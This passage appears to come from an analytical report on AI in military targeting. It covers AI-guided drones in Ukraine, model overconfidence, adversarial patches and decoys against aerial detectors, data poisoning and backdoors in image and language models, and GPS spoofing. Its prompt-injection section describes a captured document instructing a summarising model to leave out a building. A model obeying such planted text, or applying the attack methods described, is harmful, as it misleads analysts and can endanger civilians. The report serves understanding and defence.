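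The software still has to cope with images that differ from its training data, because the target grows in the frame, the angle changes and smoke or trees may get in the way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

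Both problems seem to have eased since. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. A pilot with the call sign Mex said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank about 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*.

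In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced the results of a trial with seven manufacturers. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which required two hits in three attempts. Sixteen months earlier, a manufacturer had said FPV drones could not do this, though the trial took place on a test range and used fairly large drones.

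A drone can pass this test even if it often misses. One that hits on half its attempts would pass half the time, and one that hits on 70% would pass 78% of the time. A test range also lacks much of what causes failures at the front, such as camouflage, smoke and enemy fire.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance has risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without the number of attempts, it is unclear whether guided drones hit more often or Ukraine flew more of them.

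### The lost chance to call off an attack

A pilot who still has video can break off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target or if what looked like a launcher turns out, close up, to be a lorry. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is long enough for the pilot to turn it away. The pilot can no longer do this after the link drops.

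Jamming takes away the pilot's chance to call off an attack, whether or not the drone has terminal guidance. An unguided drone that loses its link usually misses or crashes, so jamming stops some attacks that the pilot would have wanted to call off, but a drone with terminal guidance completes them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 drones lose their links in the final seconds, and that 10% of them hit without guidance and 70% hit with it. Guidance then raises hits from 60 to 420. If the pilot would have broken off 1% of these attacks had the video continued, wrongful hits rise from about 0.6 to 4.2, which is small beside the 360 extra hits. On a supply road that civilians also use, the share might be 10%. Wrongful hits would then rise from 6 to 42, and one in ten of the extra hits would come from an attack the pilot would have stopped.

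Terminal guidance is therefore easiest to justify near the front line, where there are few civilians and a pilot has just looked at the target, and harder to justify far behind it. Axe writes that the fixed-wing drones operate across a zone about 150 miles deep and have been hitting supply convoys there since spring 2026. Pilots with guidance may also be tempted to lock on earlier and from further away, which lengthens the time when nobody can call off the attack.

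The risk grows further if the drone searches for its own target. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it looks for the target alone, and warns that an error on a long independent flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. It is often unclear whether a drone in use chooses its own targets. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the operator of the American-designed Hornet marks the target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the Hornet is said to identify targets automatically, but adds that the AI's exact role is very difficult to establish. If the Hornet does choose vehicles by itself, the problems of camouflage, unfamiliar terrain and mixed traffic fully apply to it.

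### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

As a safeguard, the drone could abort, or the analyst's screen could show a warning, when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. In the Air Force test, a threshold of 80% would not have triggered this safeguard, because the model's confidence was 90% even though about three in four of its answers were wrong.

The reason lies in how many models calculate confidence. The network first gives each possible label a raw score. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1:

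confidence in a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Suppose a familiar image gets raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "empty ground". The confidence in "launcher" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 0.94. An unfamiliar object might match all three labels badly and get −6, −9 and −10. The confidence in "launcher" is again about 0.94, because the formula depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. High confidence therefore means that "launcher" fits much better than the other listed labels, even if none of them fits. According to the review of Manson's book, early Maven algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses.

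Training makes this worse because it pushes the network's confidence in the correct label towards 1, and ordinary training does not penalise high confidence on kinds of image that the training set lacks. Developers can calibrate the scores afterwards, but they use images from known conditions, so the correction may not hold in others. The Air Force would have learned little about views from above by calibrating on oblique views of missiles.

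Several methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. One checks the size of the raw scores before softmax, which would separate the two images in the example. Another measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. A third trains several models separately and flags inputs on which they disagree. All three can fail. An unfamiliar object may get high raw scores or lie close to a familiar one, and models with the same gaps in their training data may make the same mistake.

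Alarms that flag unfamiliar images also need their own threshold. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 500 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it flags 875, which analysts could probably manage, and misses 100 unfamiliar ones. If 8,000 are unfamiliar, as might happen in a snowy campaign with a detector trained on almost no images of snow, it flags 6,500 and misses 1,600. Sending about two thirds of the images back to people is the right response, but it removes most of the speed the army bought the system for.

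Such alarms mainly help with new inputs. When only the proportions change, each image looks normal, so staff have to compare the overall mix of detections with what they expect. When an indicator changes its meaning, the data may look the same as before, and staff need outside evidence to discover, for example, that a new address no longer suggests a fighter. Good camouflage can also defeat the alarm, because an image of a well-hidden vehicle looks like an ordinary picture of a wood.

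A drone that has lost its link can't alert an operator when an alarm goes off, so designers have to decide beforehand whether it should continue or abort. If it is set to abort, every false alarm prevents a hit. The drone's computer also has to be small and light, as DroneXL notes, so it has little capacity to run several models at once.

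## Deceiving the sensor with patches, camouflage and decoys

An enemy with no access to a targeting algorithm can still change what the algorithm's sensor records. Soldiers can throw a net over a launcher or park a wooden dummy beside a road. In principle, they can also print an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make an image-recognition model err. Armies have long used nets and dummies in war, but the evidence for patches comes almost entirely from simulations and small trials. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has stated that nobody has shown such attacks in operational settings.

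### Why a small pattern can change the output

A neural network turns an image into raw scores by multiplying pixel values by learned weights and adding up the results. A very simple network might have one layer, take images of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and use weights that are all either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 then changes the raw score for "launcher" by 0.001. If every pixel changes by 0.01, randomly up or down, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. But if an attacker knows the weights and changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10. A person would hardly notice the change in brightness, but the fall in the score is large. In the earlier softmax example, a gap of only 3 between "launcher" and "lorry" produced a confidence of 0.94.

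Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. Real networks have many layers, but software can still calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights and reduce errors. An attacker uses them to adjust the image instead.

An enemy can't adjust every pixel that a drone's camera records, so a patch makes large changes in a small area. In the example, changing 500 pixels by 0.2 each also lowers the score by 10. The patch doesn't have to touch the object, because a detector also uses the surroundings to identify it. *CBA* (2023), for instance, attacks aerial detectors with patterns in the background.

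### The patch objective

Two experiments with aerial images, Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, and Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use versions of the same objective. In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern P that gives the lowest value of

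E[S(x, t(P))] + a × N(P) + b × V(P)

- S is the detector's score for the object that the attacker wants to hide. Woo and Lee use the highest "objectness" score in the image, which expresses how strongly the detector's calculation supports the presence of any object at all.
- x is an image of the scene, and t is a random combination of viewing angle, distance, lighting and printing effects. t(P) is the pattern as a camera would record it under that combination.
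- E is the average over many images and combinations. It is there because a pattern computed for a single view usually fails when the camera moves.
- N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.
- V is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since a distant camera blurs fine speckle.
- a and b set how heavily the two penalties count.

The software starts with a pattern, calculates the gradient, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats this thousands of times. The smoothness penalty can help the attack up to a point. Without the penalty, one of Woo and Lee's patterns cut the objectness score by 33% in digital tests. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81%, but a very heavy one, which left a nearly uniform colour, lowered it to 47%.

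Shrestha and colleagues measured how printing changes colours instead of using the usual penalty for unprintable ones. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than those requested. Fine detail is also lost with distance. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image.

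The average in the formula also has a weakness, which Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-PGA*. A pattern can have a good average and still fail badly from certain angles or in certain light. A drone circling a vehicle needs only one such angle to find it, so their method gives more weight to the combinations of angle and light in which the pattern works worst.

All these methods need the gradient, so the attacker must have a copy of the model or something close to it. Woo and Lee assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector and describe the result as an upper bound. An enemy in war would usually have to compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also worked on the real one.

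### From eyeglasses to aerial images

Early printed attacks worked at close range. Den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, describe several: a patch that changed a classifier's label for a whole image, eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and a board and a sweater that stopped detectors from finding the person behind them. They knew of no earlier attempt to hide objects in aerial images. Their own patches were less effective at greater viewing distances.

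Researchers then tested printed patches in aerial imagery. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), Du and colleagues placed them on or near their targets under different lighting. They reported that the attack also worked on real cars, but Shrestha and colleagues recount that Hartnett and colleagues later found printed attacks on overhead detectors much harder than earlier work had implied. Many other studies tested attacks only digitally. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), which proposed patches to hide aircraft, noted that several earlier attacks had not been physically tested.

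### What printing takes away

Woo and Lee compared digital and printed patterns. They adapted a widely used detector, YOLOv3, to overhead pictures of cars and computed two kinds of pattern to deceive it. One was a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. They then filmed three cars with printed patterns, in a street from a height of about 40 metres and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

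The ground strips worked best in digital tests but lost much of their effect when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips must line up exactly with the car, and that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt this alignment, whereas a roof patch moves with the vehicle. In the street, the printed roof patch did about as well as the digital one. In the car park its effect varied widely, a result missing from the paper's abstract.

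Lowering a car's score hides it from the software only if the score falls below the threshold. If a car would normally score 0.95 and the threshold is 0.4, the best car-park result would reduce the score to about 0.20 and hide the car. The worst would reduce it only to 0.71, and the software would still detect the car.

Part of the effect comes simply from covering the car. In the digital tests, the detector's mean average precision, a measure that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones, was 56% on unaltered images. A random pattern on the roof reduced it to 20% and the computed pattern reduced it to 6%, so random colours account for about 72% of the fall. The computation mattered more for the objectness score, which the computed pattern cut by 73% and the random one by 29%. The printed trials included no random patch, so it is unclear how much of their effect came from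 the computation.

Shrestha and colleagues focused on whether a computed pattern fools detectors more often than an ordinary decal of the same size. They tested two-metre decals of both kinds on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. Against four detectors, the computed pattern's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary decal's.

Shrestha and colleagues also put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each pose with and without the decal. In 21 pairs of photographs from distances that matched the simulation, the detector found the vehicle every time. The decal worked only once, at closer range. Twenty-one failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3% at 95% confidence. The comparable simulation had given 12.1%, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would occur about 7% of the time. The trial therefore could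 not show that printing had removed the effect, and the researchers say that nobody should cite the 13.3% limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

Lou and colleagues covered a whole car with a computed pattern. It reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 0.53 to 0.02 in simulation and from 0.91 to 0.28 on a printed 1:24 toy car. GCAC, an earlier method they tested for comparison, weakened more in print, cutting average precision by 77% in simulation but only 38% on the toy. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the simulated and printed tests covered different conditions, which is also why the unaltered cars scored so differently. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the toy, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real car.

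| Experiment | Measure | On screen | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, roof patch | Cut in objectness score | 73% | 66–80% in the street, 25–79% in the car park |
| Woo and Lee, ground strips | Cut in objectness score | 86% | 25–57% in the street |
| Lou and colleagues, whole car | Cut in average precision | 96% | 69% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, decal | Share of vehicles hidden | 12% | 0 of 21 |

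The attack loses some of its strength even before printing, because one printable pattern has to work on every vehicle and from every view. Shrestha and colleagues also attacked a model that labels each pixel of an image as vehicle or background. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures, with no limits on colour, it erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch itself. A single printable pattern for all vehicles and views erased 3%. A picture of a vanished vehicle may therefore show a pattern made for that picture alone, which is of little use against a moving drone. The general pattern also worked less well from greater heights. From almost directly overhead, it succeeded in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

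Results vary just as much when the attacker does not have the target model. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide a person from drones. In digital tests, it hid the wearer 93% of the time from the detector used to design it, 66% of the time from YOLOv8 and 40% of the time from YOLOv3. They then filmed one person in the printed clothes from a drone and reported strong results, but a test with one wearer is little evidence of how the clothes would perform on other bodies or in other places.

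Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory used an image generator to repaint whole vehicles in the style of their surroundings (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*). On aerial photographs, this reduced one detector's average precision from 98% to between 18% and 28%, depending on how they chose the style. The camouflage also worked well against detectors they had not used to design it. Large models that interpret both images and text correctly judged whether a picture contained a vehicle 96% of the time before the repainting and about 11% afterwards.

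Lou and colleagues found that large models were more resistant. Their pattern lowered the average precision of DINO, a vision model trained on very broad data, only from 0.90 to 0.74. The results may differ because the studies used different attacks. Repainting a car to resemble grass or trees removes much of the visible evidence that it is a car, and a larger model cannot recover evidence that is missing from the image. But Fang and colleagues edited photographs, and their only physical test projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models. They acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

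### Hiding a launcher and faking one

All five of these 2026 experiments tested ways to hide something. A patch could also make a civilian bus look like a missile launcher. This matters more for civilians, because the attacker only misses a target when a launcher is hidden, but a false launcher can draw fire onto the people inside the bus.

Faking an object is mathematically similar to hiding one, except that the attacker raises the score for a chosen wrong label instead of lowering the score for the right one. Faking is probably harder in practice, because hiding an object only requires a score below the threshold, while faking one requires a specific label to score above it in enough successive images to pass the tracking stage.

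There is almost no direct public evidence for this attack on military targeting. Early patches that changed an image's label, and eyeglasses that made a model identify the wearer as someone else, show that printed patterns can produce a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, but only at close range and with other kinds of model. Shrestha and colleagues accidentally found a weaker, related effect. Their model had partly missed the plain roof of a box truck, and adding decals made it mark *more* of the truck as vehicle, as did a plain grey square. This improved the recognition of a real vehicle, which is far from making a model classify a civilian vehicle as military.

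A person who looks at the image would probably see a bus with a strange pattern on its roof. In a decision-support system, however, people might not look at images in which the software found nothing, so human review protects better against false launchers than against hidden ones. An autonomous weapon, or a drone that selects its own target after losing its link, has no such review.

Hiding military equipment can also harm civilians indirectly. If the algorithm starts to give an enemy's launchers lower scores, the attacker may lower the detection threshold to find them again, and so accept more false positives. And if an army disguises its launchers as lorries, its opponent has a reason to suspect every lorry.

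### Ordinary camouflage and decoys

Armies have much simpler ways to deceive a sensor than printed patches. The 2022 survey of physical attacks calls the camouflage net the conventional answer to drone surveillance. Ordinary camouflage works in war, and the Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk blamed it for the targets that automatic targeting misses. An army doesn't need a copy of the enemy's model to use a net, which hides a vehicle from both people and software. A printed patch usually has strong contrasts, which Fang and colleagues note can make it conspicuous to human observers.

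Decoys work by resembling real targets. In 1944 the Allies set up dummy tanks and landing craft in England to mislead German commanders about where they would invade. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the dummies and passed on their positions. The officials had an interest in advertising this success, and there is no sign that an algorithm chose the targets. But a detector trained on pictures of real launchers would probably have labelled the dummies as launchers too.

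These dummies are the closest documented case of a harmless object drawing fire because it looked military. The danger to civilians depends mostly on where soldiers put them. A missile that would be wasted on a plywood launcher in an empty field can kill people if the launcher stands in a village.

Retraining may remove the flaw that a patch exploits in one model or a family of models. With a good decoy there may be no flaw to repair, because the dummy and the real launcher look the same at the sensor's resolution. Telling them apart then requires better evidence, such as a sharper image, a heat reading or a record of whether the object has ever moved.

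### Defences and their costs

The usual defence against patches is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images with the correct labels to the training set. In its full form, the software searches for a harmful pattern at each training step and adjusts the weights to resist it. A ten-step search means that training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. Models trained this way often lose some accuracy on ordinary images, and they may still fail against types of pattern left out of training. Woo and Lee recommend training with patches in places where an enemy could put them, such as roofs and the ground beside vehicles, rather than only with faint changes to pixels.

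Software can also look for the patch and blur it or fill it in, but this may erase genuine detail, such as unit markings or a red cross on a roof. Many of these filters look for sharp local contrasts. Shrestha and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that such filters will have more trouble finding printable patterns, which contain less fine detail. They also warn that tests of a defence need an ordinary decal of the same size as the patch for comparison. Without one, the defence may appear to counter a computed pattern when it has only dealt with an object that covers part of the roof.

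Woo and Lee also propose checking successive video frames. A vehicle that disappears from the detections for half a second and reappears in the same place is suspicious. The check takes little computation, but it delays the decision and does not help if the patch works in every frame.

Combining different types of sensor makes deception harder because a printed colour pattern does not change a vehicle's radar echo and barely affects the heat from its engine. But two sensors cost and weigh more than one and have to observe the same place at nearly the same time, which is difficult for a small drone. Designers also have to decide what the system does when the sensors give conflicting readings. Enemies can respond with decoys that contain heaters and radar reflectors.

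Suppose that 10,000 vehicles include 100 launchers, and that a camera and a radar each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with errors that are independent of each other. The camera alone finds 90 launchers and wrongly marks 495 other vehicles. If the system marks a vehicle only when both sensors identify it as a launcher, it finds 81 launchers and wrongly marks about 25 other vehicles. If one sensor's identification is enough, it finds 99 launchers and wrongly marks about 965 other vehicles.

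Now suppose the enemy fits every launcher with a patch that always defeats the camera. A system that requires both sensors to agree finds none of them, while one that accepts a detection from either sensor still finds 90 by radar. If the enemy instead puts patterns on civilian vehicles that make the camera label them as launchers, the system that accepts either sensor marks all of them. The one that requires agreement marks only the 5% that the radar also mistakes for launchers. Requiring agreement therefore protects civilians better, but it lets an enemy hide a launcher by deceiving only one sensor.

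## Hacking the model, the data and the network

Besides using patches and decoys to change the scene in front of a sensor, an enemy can tamper with the targeting system itself or the information that reaches it. It can do this through the training data, the model's supplier, a software update, the stored target records, the data link or the satellite navigation signal. The evidence for these attacks is uneven. Armies use false navigation signals in war, and American testers have repeatedly broken into weapons under development. Planting hidden behaviour in a model has so far been demonstrated only in the laboratory.

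### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. The attacker must control some of the training images or their labels, perhaps through a labelling contractor or a website where the developer collects images. If the attacker relabels launchers as lorries, the model receives contradictory examples and starts to miss launchers. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning attacks on military object detectors, notes that testers would notice a detector that failed on a whole class of objects.

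A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker might add a small coloured square to some of the training pictures of launchers and label only those pictures "lorry". Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce this quantity:

average error = (total error on clean images + total error on poisoned images) ÷ number of images

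One set of weights can make both totals small, because no clean image contains the square. The model learns to label a plain launcher "launcher" and a launcher with a coloured square "lorry". The operator would see correct labels until the marked launcher appeared, which the model would label "lorry" with high confidence.

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because few or none of its images contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in five of 10,000 test images and the detector gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, for example from 95% to 94.95%.

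*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured this on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen label in 97% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on clean digit images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss on clean clothing images was 3.3 points, when 20% of the training data was poisoned. One digit classifier trained on 5% poisoned data scored slightly higher on clean images than the unpoisoned version, so a buyer comparing only accuracy would have chosen the poisoned one.

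Object detectors are harder to attack than these simple classifiers. *BadDet+* (2026) describes two main attacks, which make the detector either mislabel an object carrying the trigger or fail to detect it. According to the paper, earlier attacks of both kinds had limited practical effect, and researchers had tested them only with the trigger at a fixed position on the object.

The trigger for a backdoor does not have to look suspicious. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists T-shirts, Post-it notes and exercise balls among the triggers researchers have used. Attackers who plant a backdoor can choose a convenient trigger because they create the flaw themselves, whereas an adversarial patch has to exploit a flaw the model already has.

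### How little poisoned data is enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion adjustable weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

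With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, when they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

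The principle seems to carry over to some image models, but the figure of 250 does not. The best evidence comes from CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the attack success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. An attack on a single chosen image needed about 35 samples to reach that level. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that attacks on CLIP models can succeed almost every time with 0.01% of the data poisoned, which would be 300 pictures in a set of three million.

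There is less evidence for detectors that draw boxes around objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) trained the detector YOLOv3 with an unusual trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success levelled off once about 0.9% of the training images were poisoned, which would be 180 images in a set of 20,000, while normal detection stayed stable. The number and the share of poisoned images rose together in that test, so it cannot show which of them matters. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about pictures. Some image triggers worked poorly with 1% of the data poisoned and reliably with about 5%, but at that level the model's ordinary performance varied noticeably, which might alert a careful tester.

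An attacker may need to poison only a few pictures in a small military image set, but the set is also small enough for people to inspect every picture. An inspector would probably catch a launcher labelled "lorry" but could easily miss a clean-label attack, in which the attacker changes the images only subtly and the labels stay correct.

Software can help find poisoned samples in larger datasets. Huang and colleagues found that these samples lie in unusually sparse regions of a CLIP model's internal representation, where few other samples resemble them. Their detector can clean a set of millions of images within 15 minutes on four graphics processors. This is a strong result, but it applies to one family of models, and an attacker who knows the method may find a way round it.

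### Suppliers and software updates

Developers often start from a model that someone else has trained and adapt it with their own images. An attacker who controls that base model can plant a backdoor in it without access to the army's data, and the model would still do well in the army's tests. This is a supply-chain risk, the risk that a component from outside contains a flaw or hidden function. Huang and colleagues found the same unintentional backdoor in a widely used public image set and in a popular open-source model trained on it. A deliberate backdoor could spread the same way.

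Retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean training weakened backdoors only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the data. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full safety training that developers give commercial models.

An enemy must control the supplier's computers or the channel that delivers the files to attack through a software update. The operator would see a routine update with a new version number. The update could replace the model, but changing one setting, such as the detection threshold, might be enough.

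The standard protection is a digital signature. The supplier's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The weapon computes the hash again and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If the file has changed since it was signed, the check fails and the weapon rejects the update. A signature proves only that the file came from the supplier and hasn't been altered since, so it gives no protection if an attacker was inside the supplier's network when the file was signed, or if the training data was poisoned months before.

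Armies that refuse updates to avoid this risk leave known flaws unrepaired. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that officials in one weapons programme were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months. Some deployed weapons could receive fixes only when they returned to particular locations.

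### Target records and prompt injection

An attacker who can write to the target database can alter targeting information without deceiving any model. Changing a latitude by 0.001 degrees moves the aim point about 111 metres. Deleting a hospital from a list of protected sites could make it look like any other building. The operator would see a complete file in the usual format, as with an outdated record.

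Access control limits who can make such changes. An analyst may need to read a record but not alter its coordinates, and the system can require a second person to approve any change to a protected site's record. Staff can also compare the coordinates with a recent image from a separate source that the attacker has not reached.

Much of the intelligence used to identify a target is text, such as intercepted messages, informants' reports and captured documents. If a language model summarises this text, an attacker may be able to manipulate the summary without access to the network, by hiding instructions in text the model will read. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the analyst's request and the documents as a single sequence of text, and cannot always distinguish instructions from source material. For example, a line in a captured document might instruct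 the model to leave a certain building out of the summary. If the model follows the instruction, the analyst sees a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing.

A false report can mislead a human reader too, but an injected instruction can also affect how the model treats every other document in the same batch, so one planted page could cause it to ignore nine genuine ones. Summarising each document separately reduces this danger. Linking every statement to its source passage also helps, although links do not show what a summary leaves out. The most dependable precaution is to limit what the model can do. If it can only write summaries, a hidden instruction could still lead it to mislead an analyst, but could not make it edit target records or send strike requests.

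### Data links and navigation signals

An enemy needs a radio within range to attack a data link. Jamming requires little else, and it makes the operator's video freeze or disappear. Inserting false messages is much harder, because the attacker must also imitate the link's format and defeat its encryption. If this succeeded, the operator would see a track or video that looks genuine. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from the right sender, also protects against false messages. Time stamps help to expose an old recording replayed as live video.

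In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept unencrypted video from American Predator drones. The militants did not alter the video. US officials acknowledged the problem but said there was no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone.

Satellite navigation is easier to falsify. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, and combines several distances into a position. The signals are very weak by the time they arrive, and the format of civilian signals is public, so an attacker can transmit stronger imitations with slightly wrong timing, which is called spoofing. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes a calculated distance by about 300 metres.

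Spoofing can misdirect a strike even if the targeting algorithm works perfectly. A drone typically calculates a target's coordinates from its own position, the direction of its camera and the distance to the target. If false signals shift the drone's calculated position 500 metres to the east, the coordinates it calculates for a missile launcher shift by the same amount. The operator sees a correctly labelled launcher at a plausible position on the map, but a missile sent to those coordinates would hit whatever is 500 metres east of the launcher. Terminal guidance avoids this error in the last seconds of flight because it steers by the image.

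Armies openly use false navigation signals in war. In April 2024, people in Tel Aviv found that their phones showed them in Beirut, and an Israeli military spokesman confirmed that the army was disrupting satellite navigation as a defence. Ukrainian officials have also credited spoofing with sending Russian attack drones off course. These cases confirm that spoofing works on navigation, but they do not show that anyone has altered a targeting model.

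Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate than civilian ones, and special antennas can reject signals that arrive from the wrong direction. A drone can also measure its own movements with inertial sensors or compare the ground below with a stored map. But inertial estimates drift over time, and map matching is less reliable over snow, water or a heavily shelled town.

### What testers found in American weapons

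*AutoDetect* argues that some poisoning attacks are unrealistic, partly because strict military security protects data and imaging equipment. GAO's 2018 findings make it unwise to assume such protection. Nearly all the major weapons that the Pentagon operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had mission-critical vulnerabilities. One two-person team gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, which is the access an attacker would need to alter a target record. Some programmes did better, and one system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access.

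The operators' reactions are just as relevant to targeting. When one team rebooted a system, its operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes. Another system detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it. In a third case, the programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

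These results come from weapons in development, and developers may have fixed the flaws before troops received them. GAO did not single out AI. But the tests may understate the danger, because one team had only 41 hours with a system, while a determined enemy could spend months or years.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that testing during development had increased, but that three of the five programmes it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Army has since issued guidance on such requirements. In May 2026 Navy officials told GAO they expected to finish their own guidance, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

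GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that fewer major programmes completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster track for prototypes and early fielding, four of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving on, compared with three of 12 the year before. The numbers are too small for the fall from 25% to 21% to mean much, but both figures are low. The programme for the B-52 bomber's new radar, which is meant to support navigation and targeting, plans two key cybersecurity tests after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix.

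Most of the programmes also lack a strategy for zero trust, an approach in which a system verifies every user and device, including those already inside the network. Some programmes told GAO they had no network connection, but GAO's 2018 report noted that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers.

### The Army's prototype command network

A more recent case is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Reuters saw the memo and reported on it in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system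 ‘very high risk’* (2025), published by BNN Bloomberg.

Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. He warned that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

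Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce such flaws. These replies are compatible with the memo, because an early prototype can have serious faults that its makers later fix, and the flaws Chiulli counted were in third-party applications.

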